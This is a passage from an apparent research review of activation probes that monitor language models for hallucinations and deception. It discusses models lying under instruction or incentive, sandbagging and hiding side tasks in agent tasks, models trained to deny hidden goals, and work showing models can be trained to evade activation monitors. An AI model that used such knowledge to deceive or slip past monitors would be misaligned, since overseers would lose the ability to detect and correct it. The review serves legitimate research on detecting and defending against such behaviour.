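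A monitor can also act on its scores. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model and replied "I don't know".

| Llama 3.3 70B, share of all questions | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 76.1% | 19.1% |
| Answered correctly | 21.2% | 9.6% |
| Answered wrongly | 54.9% | 9.5% |

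Accuracy on the attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the system lost 55% of its correct answers. In the other four models, the loss ranged from 46% to 71%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For each correct answer it gave up, the system avoided 3.9 wrong ones. Declining questions at random would have avoided 2.6, because the model was wrong so often, so the monitor itself accounts for the other 1.3. Obeso and colleagues consider the trade-off impractical for users who expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

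### The delay between an error and the alarm

In "born in 2002", the probe's score rises at "02", when the wrong year is already complete. It rises this late because correctness is easiest to read at the last answer token or just after it. If the system shows each token as the model produces it, the reader sees the error before the monitor flags it.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treated the problem as one of detecting a change in a stream of data, as in quality control on a production line. Theory gives an approximate lower limit on the average delay:

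delay ≥ ln γ / D

Here γ is the average number of correct tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence that each wrong token provides, measured in nats. For RAGTruth, Itkin estimated D at 3.5. Allowing one false alarm per 100 correct tokens gives ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

Real detectors were far slower. At the same false alarm rate, the fastest took 11.5 tokens on average and caught only 24% of the first errors in a response. Another caught 40% but took 17.9 tokens. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even correct alarms often came after the passage had ended. The allowed false alarm rate was also high, at roughly one alarm per correct response of average length (about 120 tokens).

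Itkin's detectors used features such as overlap with the source documents and word probabilities. The fastest one extracted only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats of information per token, and rescaling its scores could not recover the rest. Itkin suggests that activations might separate right from wrong tokens better. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), which uses activations, reports 72% precision and 68% recall on hallucinated entities. Its alarm comes about 1.2 tokens after an error starts, which is long enough for a short name to appear in full. The two studies used different data and false alarm rates, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from activations.

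### Halting, buffering, marking and checking first

A system can respond to this delay in several ways, which differ in what the monitor can read and how much damage a false alarm causes.

| Response | Text available to the monitor | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | Everything up to the alarm | The user loses the rest of the answer |
| Hold back a few tokens | The entity and what follows it | The model rewrites a correct passage |
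| Mark the text afterwards | The whole response, if necessary | A correct detail looks doubtful |
| Check before generation | The question | The system searches or declines needlessly |

Halting suits short answers, as in the SimpleQA experiment, where the system could replace the answer before anyone saw it. It works badly for long ones. If an answer contains 60 correct entities and the monitor wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of reaching the end without a false alarm is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would stop 45% of such answers.

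A short buffer addresses the delay by letting the model run slightly ahead of the displayed text, so that the system shows an entity only after the monitor has processed all of it. 90% of the labelled passages had 13 tokens or fewer, so a buffer of 14 tokens would cover most of them along with the token that follows. At 50 tokens per second, the text would start 0.28 seconds later and then appear at normal speed. A buffer of this size would help less with detectors as slow as Itkin's, whose alarms often came later than that.

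When a monitor flags a hallucination, the system still needs a way to produce better text. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried steering seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along the probe's direction, but this didn't correct hallucinations in any of them. A direction that can be used to detect errors evidently can't always be used to correct them.

Prasad and colleagues instead asked the model to reconsider each flagged entity in a separate context and either keep, retract or correct it. They trained the model to do this by using further probes to reward good revisions. Of the hallucinations the monitor caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. The complete system, which inserted the revisions into the text and chose the best of 32 attempts each time, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original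 model. Most of this reduction came from the model making fewer errors in the rest of the answer once its text contained corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels and graded the results, so any blind spots it has would affect both.

A monitor's flaws do the least harm when it marks the text afterwards, because the delay hardly matters and a false alarm doesn't remove any text. The monitor can also pass its flags to a slower check before showing them. In the example with 63 entities, searching the web for only the eight flagged ones would take about an eighth as many searches and could clear most of the six false alarms. These searches could not find the errors that the monitor had missed.

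Checking before generation avoids the delay. Roy and colleagues see this as the natural use for probes, because measures based on output probabilities detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model they tested above 410 million parameters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did better in long text, but their results on trivia were mixed, so the ranking seems to depend on the task. For a long answer, scoring the question has a more basic weakness, which is that the score doesn't identify which of the 63 entities will be wrong.

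Some systems check for hallucinations immediately before each word. *HALMES* (2026), designed for models that describe images, uses attention patterns over the last few tokens to predict whether the next noun will be a hallucination. *Token-Guard* (2026) scores each candidate token before accepting it, based on the token's probability and how well it fits the activations of the text so far. Both can act before the error appears, but they have to assess a name before the model has finished writing it, and a wrong name can start with the same token as the right one.

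## Deception monitors and the choice of tokens

A hallucination monitor checks for signs that a model is uncertain of the answer, but a model that deceives may be confident of the correct one. For example, a model instructed to mislead users about Connecticut can represent Hartford as the capital in its activations while writing "New Haven". A deception monitor therefore has to detect a conflict between the statement and what the model represents as true, and uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate that conflict.

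Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call such a statement a knowing falsehood. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The prompt clearly establishes it, for example through the output of a software tool.
- The model says it when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie.
- The model could only have done well in training by learning it.

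An outside reader can recognise the lie from the text alone only if it is of the first kind. The definition leaves out statements that are true but misleading.

### Certainty during a lie

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested whether low confidence reveals deception. They instructed three open reasoning models to answer questions either truthfully or falsely. In some scenarios, they gave the models an incentive to mislead without telling them to. A separate language model labelled each response as deceptive or not after reading the reasoning and the answer.

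The researchers averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in each response. The table shows AUROCs on DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting motives, when a low average counts as the sign of deception.

| Model | All instructions | Without instructions to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.856 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.463 | 0.603 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.401 | 0.522 |

In the first column, deceptive responses had lower token probabilities than honest ones for GPT-OSS but higher ones for GLM, so a rule that worked for one model would give reversed results on the other. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, which affect the wording of both honest and deceptive responses. Without instructions to lie, the reversal disappears, but token probabilities distinguish GLM's deceptive responses from its honest ones at close to chance. The 0.754 for GPT-OSS comes from only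 33 deceptive responses.

The models' stated confidence depended on what the researchers asked. The models rated how likely the answer was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it ("commitment"). When told to answer falsely, the models gave their deceptive answers an average belief of 0.05 to 0.12 and a commitment of 0.21 to 0.52. Telling Qwen to report the highest confidence it could justify raised its commitment on one set of questions from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief stayed below 0.1.

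A belief of 0.05 is a confident judgment that the answer is false. Low belief also identified deception that nobody had requested, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM. This method works only if the model reports its belief truthfully and has not come to treat the false answer as true.

### Probes trained on paired instructions

Probes don't rely on what the model reports. The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) uses the same design and explains how it works.

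Each training example begins with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same prewritten fact as the model's response to both instructions. They record the activations at the response tokens and train a logistic regression probe to predict which instruction came before. They exclude the instruction's tokens because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal the label.

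To monitor a new response, the probe scores each token, and the monitor compares the average with a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. In one scenario, the model hid that it had traded on insider information. In another, it deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the range of AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. The training data contained only simple facts, so the probe generalized well beyond it. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and Natarajan and colleagues found that their version often flagged fiction.

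Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five response tokens when training the probe. "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" might be cut to "The blue whale is the", which could continue with "largest" or "smallest". The shortened text is the same under the honest and deceptive instructions, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The researchers interpret this difference as the model's intent to be honest or to deceive. If the probe were trained on the completed sentence, it could respond to whether the statement was true. The completed sentence would also be a bad example of deception, because it is true even under the deceptive instruction.

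The cut probably dates from the original probes. Bajwa and Poesio, who reuse Apollo's design, remove the last five words and quote the original paper's claim that the remaining difference should represent intent. In their shortened example about Pluto, the probe reads 7 of the prompt's 56 tokens.

### Four places to read

Deception probes can read at several positions, which differ in the information available and in how they fail.

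| Position | Available information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Instructions and incentives | Honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt get the same score |
| All response tokens, averaged | The statement as the model writes it | Formatting and unrelated text affect the average |
| Last response token or tokens | The complete response | The result depends on how the response ends |
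| Reply to a follow-up question | The complete response and a question about it | The question changes the activations |

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and response tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
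|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Response tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The wording of the two instructions mattered more than a hundred times as much as the choice of tokens, but this ratio depends on the options compared. The researchers wrote dozens of pairs of instructions, covering subjects from white lies to forgery. For tokens, they compared only the first five, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat template's own tokens. No option read only the last token or used the highest score. The result suggests that these five options are nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't show that position is unimportant in general.

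In a small 2026 experiment, probe performance depended heavily on the choice of tokens. A researcher trained probes on role-playing dialogues in which a character has a reason to lie, and tested them on 912 sandbagging responses. One probe used the average activation over the whole response, and another used the average over the last four tokens. The researcher then replaced each test response with a standard sentence ending in the same multiple-choice answer. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B.

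| Tokens averaged | Original response | Standard sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change in wording improved one probe and made the other worse. The whole-response probe ranked most of the original honest responses as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Someone who tested only that probe might conclude that role-playing and sandbagging have opposite representations, but the last four tokens show no such reversal.

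The experiment has serious limits. It used one small model, one standard sentence, and responses that the model had not written. The standard sentence also removed the reasoning that had justified the label "deceptive". Each way of averaging had its own probe, so the probe's training changed along with the tokens. A score based only on which dataset a question came from predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have used the same information. Neither probe worked well enough to use as a monitor.

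The same position number can refer to different kinds of token in different models. Jayabahu points out that the marker opening the model's turn takes several tokens in Llama and fewer in Gemma. So the third token from the end of the prompt may belong to the marker in one model and to the user's message in another. Researchers comparing models should identify each position by its role, such as the last token of the user's message.

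### Asking about the last response

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried adding the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?" to the conversation, filling in "No" as the model's reply, and applying a probe there. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that this separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly in the original study.

With a follow-up question, the probe always scores the same kind of text, a short reply to a known question, whether the model has written one sentence or a long computer program. Attention can bring information about the original response into the tokens of that reply, as it does at the punctuation after an answer.

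Hollinsworth and colleagues developed this method further. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question and a reply that is either true or false. To monitor a model, they fill in both "Yes" and "No" as replies and use the difference between the two probe scores. Suppose the question is "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" If the model did, "No" is a lie and might score 0.8, while "Yes" scores 0.3, for a difference of 0.5. If an unusual conversation raises both scores by the same amount, the difference does not change.

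They tested this on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks for AI agents that use software tools. In some runs, they gave the agent a hidden side task that the user had not requested. The monitor's question came after every tool call. The monitor was meant to flag the steps from the first harmful action onwards, without flagging earlier steps or honest runs.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a false alarm rate of 1%, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps by the agent Qwen3.5-397B than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The researchers set each threshold using the test runs, so false alarm rates could be higher in practice.

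They also compared probes that read one token with probes that read several. The simpler probes read only the last token of the filled-in reply. The others read every token of the follow-up question and the reply, but none of the agent's earlier text. When Kimi K3 was the agent, the probes that read all these tokens had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for linear probes and 0.94 for small neural networks that read only the last token. For the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four types of probe were within 0.05 of each other. The probes that read more tokens also combined layers differently, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole gain.

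Changing the wording of the question moved the AUROC by up to 0.33 for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but by at most 0.06 for versions with at least 9 billion parameters. In a second set of agent tasks with long runs, the general question produced too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. A monitor for unknown kinds of misbehaviour could not use such a specific question.

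A high score after a follow-up does not show that the model represented its response as a lie while writing it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains why with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number, plays several turns, and then asks for the number. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token until the final answer, which it samples at random. Repeated games can end with different numbers even though every activation before the last question is identical. The model therefore has not settled on a number before the user asks for it.

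Asad and colleagues trained a probe at the token just before the model judged whether a response was deceptive, and it reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. When they applied the probe's direction to the average activation from when the model wrote the responses, the AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.69, no better than many random directions achieved. This gives no evidence that the same signal was present during writing, but it doesn't rule out an earlier signal, because the average mostly reflected other properties, such as the length of the response. Detecting a lie after it is written may be enough for an alarm, provided the model is asked to judge the response before the response or action takes effect.

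### The moment of commitment

To stop a lie before it appears, a monitor would need to detect when the model settles on it. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for this moment in the written reasoning of four open models. They used five settings in which the models had a reason to deceive but were not told to. In one, a player could lie about its cards, and in another, a car seller could hide defects. The researchers labeled deception using facts they controlled, such as which cards the player held.

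They stopped each chain of thought after chosen sentences and sampled 50 continuations from each point. The share that ended in deception estimates how likely the model was to deceive after writing that much. If y₁…y_k are the first k sentences, the effect of sentence k is

Δ_k = P(deception | y₁…y_k) − P(deception | y₁…y_k₋₁)

The researchers use "commitment juncture" for a rise of more than 0.3 in the estimated chance of deception. For example, the chance might rise from 20% to 60% when the seller's reasoning adds a plan not to mention the faulty brakes. With 50 samples per point, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of at most 0.1, so noise alone is unlikely to produce a rise of 0.3 at any one point. But searching each response for its largest rise makes false junctures more likely.

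| Model | Deceptive responses with a juncture | Average position in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 58.2% | 66.5% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 26.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% |

Junctures came, on average, somewhat past the middle of the reasoning. But for three of the four models, most deceptive responses had no juncture. In those cases, the chance of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start, so there was no single moment to detect.

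The researchers kept one honest and one deceptive response to each prompt, so any probe on the last prompt token would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these data. In ordinary use, such a probe could do better, because some prompts lead to deception more often than others.

Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers based on activations at the last token of the reasoning so far detected junctures with AUROCs of 0.645 to 0.714, while those based on the words reached at most 0.544. Adding measures of where the model's attention went raised the best score to 0.755. These scores are too low for a reliable alarm. The classifier's input also includes the sentence that causes the jump, so it detects a commitment just after the model has written it. That could still leave time to remove the sentence before the model answers.

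The researchers also intervened at the junctures by replacing the outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part, with outputs from an honest continuation. They chose the heads using only the card game, but the replacement lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31 to 77% in the other settings, so those settings share some of the card game's mechanism. Steering one model for 50 tokens had a smaller effect, reducing deception from 63.0% to 51.9%.

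The labels don't always match the ordinary meaning of deception. In one maze game, for example, the researchers labeled advice deceptive whenever it did not follow a shortest path, so an honest mistake would get the same label as a deliberate lie.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Jayabahu raises a more basic objection to probes trained on paired instructions. The training labels record which instruction the model received, and the responses contain no lies. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the instruction and still appear to detect lies in tests where the model obeys it.

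Jayabahu tested this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and instructs it to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In one control, Jayabahu inserted a response that stated no value, so it could not be a lie. Probes on the response tokens still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one. Their AUROC was 0.989 to 1.000 when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the game rounds and the wording of the instructions were new.

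Whether a test can separate the two explanations depends on how often the model disobeys. If d_h is the share of lies under the honest instruction and d_d the share under the deceptive one, the labels "instructed to lie" and "lied" agree at the rate

γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

In the game, Llama 3.1 8B lied to rivals in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was about 0.785. Gemma 2 9B lied in 0% and 100% of cases, so γ was 1. Gemma's instruction labels and lie labels are therefore identical, and no test on that data can show whether a probe detects instructions or lies. When Jayabahu tried to predict whether the model would obey the deceptive instruction, only two sets of examples had enough cases of both obedience and disobedience. The AUROCs on those sets were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probes did not consistently detect actual lies.

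A similar ambiguity affects probes for the truth. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma to lie to rivals, then trained a probe at the last prompt token to read the secret value. When trained only on conversations with allies, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The probe could have learned the value the model should report instead of the true value, because the two are always the same with allies. They are opposites with rivals, so a probe that tracks the value to report ranks the true values almost perfectly backwards. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

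Training the second probe required examples of the model lying and used about twice as much data. The prompt also contained the secret value, so the probe may have detected a copy of it. The experiment still shows that a score far below 0.5 is not evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth.

Test sets vary in how well they address Jayabahu's objection. In AI Liar, a set described by Bajwa and Poesio, each honest and deceptive pair has the same question and answer, and only the scenario in the prompt differs. A probe could do well on it by recognising the scenario. In their role-playing set, only the answer differs within each pair, so recognising the prompt would not help.

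The probe's success on insider trading is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) classes insider trading as spontaneous deception, so the probe could not have worked by detecting an explicit instruction to lie. The probe might still respond to situations where lying would be useful, whether or not the model lies. Natarajan and colleagues describe a case that fits this explanation, in which a model was told to protect Boeing's reputation and then asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified it correctly.

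### Transfer between kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten datasets covering different kinds of deception. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this required knowing the test results. On one set of questions where the model is under pressure to deny known facts, the AUROC was 0.374 with one set of instructions and 0.697 with another.

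For a fairer test, they generated a separate dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception and matched it with the corresponding probe in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one in 12 cases, but was among the three best in only 8. Some kinds of deception evidently share a representation, so a builder can't choose a probe by the name of its category alone.

Moustafa and colleagues found that probes transferred worse after a follow-up question. They tested Mistral Small 3.1 24B on four kinds of lie. The table shows results from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. For the last column, they trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

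| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a game | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The activations at this position contained enough information to recognise each kind of lie, but the first probe had learned a direction that didn't generalise to other kinds. Reading at the right token therefore doesn't make up for training data that lacks the relevant kind of lie.

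Larger and more varied training data may solve part of this problem. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, probes kept improving on the agent tasks as training data was added, up to the full set. The probes also detected lies that a reader could not recognise from the text. These lies came from models with a hidden goal that further training had taught them to deny. In one comparison, two models both denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. The transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

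Across eight such models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the model's own reply to the follow-up, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.908 for the probe.

The model with the lowest score had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. When the conversation included an example of this behaviour, the AUROC for its false denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not have represented itself as having the goal. Another model had learned to promote a fictional company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers and 2% of its denials to other users, both at a false alarm rate of 2%. Training had kept the model's behaviour with other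 users close to the original, so its denials to them may not have been lies. A check before release could therefore miss a hidden goal if the test conversations never activate it.

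## Why a strong signal can mislead a monitor, and how monitors are evaded

A probe with a high AUROC usually scores correct answers above wrong ones in the test data, but it may have learned something that has little to do with the model's knowledge. For example, wrong answers may be shorter than right ones, or hard questions may have longer prompts. Activations also carry information about features like length, so a probe can use them to predict correctness.

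### Predicting correctness without activations

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much of a probe's success visible features can explain. They had small models write conclusions from sets of logical premises. They then compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, covering its length, format and completeness. The last two rows of the table are for a model with 4 billion parameters.

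| Source of the correctness labels | AUROC of ten visible features | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two AI judges, strict grading | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two AI judges, lenient grading | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the features with the probe did not improve performance. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a classifier can recognise from the text.

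The keyword labels caused another problem because they counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the expected one. A longer answer is more likely to contain those words, so a probe that detects length will appear to detect correctness. Length also predicts these labels on new problems, so a transfer test does not expose the error. When the judges' grades replaced the keyword labels, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

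Probes did no better before the answer, where four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe in the transfer test.

These results don't rule out further information in the activations, and they come from a task where errors are easy to see. Visible features would probably help much less with short factual questions, where "Hartford" and "New Haven" both look like complete answers.

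Studies that compare token positions need a text-only baseline at each one, because more of the response is visible at later positions. Suppose a probe's AUROC rises from 0.75 at the last prompt token to 0.85 at the answer, while a classifier that reads only the text rises from 0.70 to 0.84. The probe scores 0.10 higher at the answer, but its advantage over the text classifier has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.01.

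| Position | Possible shortcut | Baseline to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Difficulty or type of question | A classifier that sees only the question |
| Answer and post-answer tokens | Length, format or wording of the answer | A classifier that sees only the text so far |
| Tokens in a long response | Distance from the start | A classifier that sees only the token's position |
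| Any position | Information already in the output | The model's own token probabilities |

The third shortcut can account for nearly all of a detector's response. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* reports a test that deleted the sentences before an object's name, which moved the name towards the start of the caption. A second version replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which left the name roughly where it was. For two attention-based detectors, the change of position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the fall in their scores. With one kind of prompt, detectors that depended on position did little better than chance.

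A control can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B and reached 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed information about the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. But each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing information about the source also removed information about the kind of reasoning. The experiment therefore cannot separate reasoning from format, and it doesn't show that the model represents only format.

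### A task where probes added information

Villuri and colleagues found a use for activations when a model judged a conclusion that was already in the prompt. Qwen3-0.6B read a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it wrong. The model answered YES every time.

To see whether the output still held any information, the researchers calculated

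m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers YES whenever m is above zero. All 1,200 values of m were positive, so the model answered YES every time. Their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Valid conclusions still tended to have higher values than invalid ones, which gave an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

A probe on the answer token reached an AUROC of 0.964, which is 0.076 higher than the output alone gave. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, probes added only 0.010 and 0.008. The researchers tested each probe on logical structures absent from its training data and chose its layer without using the test examples, so these small gains did not come from picking the best layer afterwards.

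The probe relied partly on how plausible a conclusion sounded, since its AUROC was still 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. The premises mattered most when a false conclusion used the same words as the true one in different roles. On those examples, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

A second task ruled out plausibility altogether. The model read a few moves on a grid and judged whether a pair of coordinates was the correct end point. For paths of two or three moves, the model's output had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had an AUROC of 0.704. For longer paths, both AUROCs were close to chance, presumably because the model had not worked out the answer.

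The tasks were artificial and the models were small, but someone building a monitor can easily check whether a new threshold on the output probabilities does as well as a probe.

### Errors made with high certainty

A monitor that flags low-confidence answers will miss any error the model makes with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold catches some of these errors but also flags more correct answers.

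In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They treated a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the question again with a different prompt, such as one that requested accurate answers. The models got 3 to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when prompted for truthful responses.

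The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43% of the wrong answers still counted as certain, so a confidence monitor using those thresholds could catch at most 57 to 91% of them.

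Sampling several answers reduced the problem but did not remove it. For the base version of Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, 39.6% of the errors looked certain by token probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy, which is computed from several sampled answers. The same confident errors tended to recur when the researchers reworded the prompt, so they were not just noise around the threshold.

Simhi and colleagues then compared ways of deciding when a model should decline to answer. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors in general but much worse on errors the model made confidently. A probe on the last token did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general, and it improved when the researchers increased the share of confident errors in its training data. The probe has an advantage because it is trained on whether answers were correct, so it does not have to reproduce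 the model's confidence.

The advantage may not extend to false facts that a model has learned, because the activations may contain no sign of a better answer. This would fit Orgad and colleagues' finding that a probe had difficulty recognising wrong answers that a model kept repeating.

### Signals that do not drive the output

Tiwari and colleagues deleted features from Gemma-2-9B to compare a truth probe with the model's behaviour. At the last prompt token, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the output was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

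Deleting the whole direction the probe reads flipped 18% of the model's true/false answers, so the direction influenced the output. Deleting 16 features from the overlap between the two rankings flipped 12%. Deleting the 16 features with the largest weights in the probe changed the probe's score more but flipped only about 7% of answers. Much of what raises or lowers the probe's score therefore has little effect on what the model writes.

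A monitor can work with a signal that the model doesn't use, because an alarm needs only a reliable association with errors. But that association may be less stable when conditions change. Suppose fine-tuning removes a feature that the probe weighs heavily but the model doesn't use. The monitor gets worse, but the model's answers stay the same, so ordinary tests of the model don't detect the problem. If the model did use the feature, losing it would probably change the answers too, and someone might notice.

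Tiwari and colleagues did not test this argument by changing the model. A signal that drives the output can also become unreliable, because a model may learn a second way to produce the same answer. Still, the argument suggests being more cautious about tokens such as those after the line break, where Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence but could not change the rating.

### Changes of format, language and model

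A probe gives a score for any activation, so reading the wrong token produces no error message. If a model ends its answer with a full stop and no line break, a monitor meant to read the line break may instead read the full stop, the marker that ends the turn, or the first word of another sentence. Kumaran and colleagues always put a line break after the answer, so their results do not show how much accuracy a monitor would lose in this case. Software can avoid some of these failures by checking which token it has found and reporting a missing reading instead of a score if the token is wrong.

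Small differences in tokenization can matter too. In multiple-choice questions, the space before the answer letter can be a separate token or part of the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that, with the original prompt, joining the space and letter raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% and cut the calibration error by about four fifths. These figures concern output probabilities, but a probe at the answer token would also receive a different activation.

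*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how changes to a statement's text affect the truth signal at its final token. The changes were typos, punctuation noise, unusual word order, and translation into French and Spanish. Across ten models, probes generally became less accurate as the text became less probable to the model. Translation reduced accuracy even though it did not make the text less probable.

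Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text, so the losses did not come only from old probes failing to transfer. The signal itself was harder to read, and adding altered examples to a monitor's training data could not fully restore it. Some of the changes may also have affected the final token directly, which matters for a probe that reads only that token. Negation had almost no effect in this test, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes' training.

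Changing the language does not always weaken the signal this much. In Singh's test on mixed Hindi and English, probes trained on one language reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they came within 0.05 of the best probe trained on mixed text. The labels are a weakness, because Singh graded answers by how many words they shared with a reference. A correct answer in English would be marked wrong against a Hindi reference, so the probes may have partly detected the language of the answer.

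Changes to the model or its standing instructions can have larger effects. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports on a model adapted to a classification task through its prompt. A probe at the last prompt position scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the original prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 after adaptation. Adding meaningless padding of the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount. Some of the drop may therefore come from the extra tokens alone, so even lengthening the system prompt is a reason to retest a monitor.

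A probe may keep working after its model is trained further, but its builder cannot assume so. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fitted to a model still in training performed little better than chance within 1,500 further training steps. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests, trained on a base model, still worked on a model derived from it. It also describes earlier work in which probes often still worked on instruction-tuned versions.

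### Defences

Deliberate evasion is a separate risk from these accidents. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers can train models to evade activation monitors. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that a deception probe can miss a model that represents no conflict between its beliefs and its conduct.

#### Several positions and held-out formats

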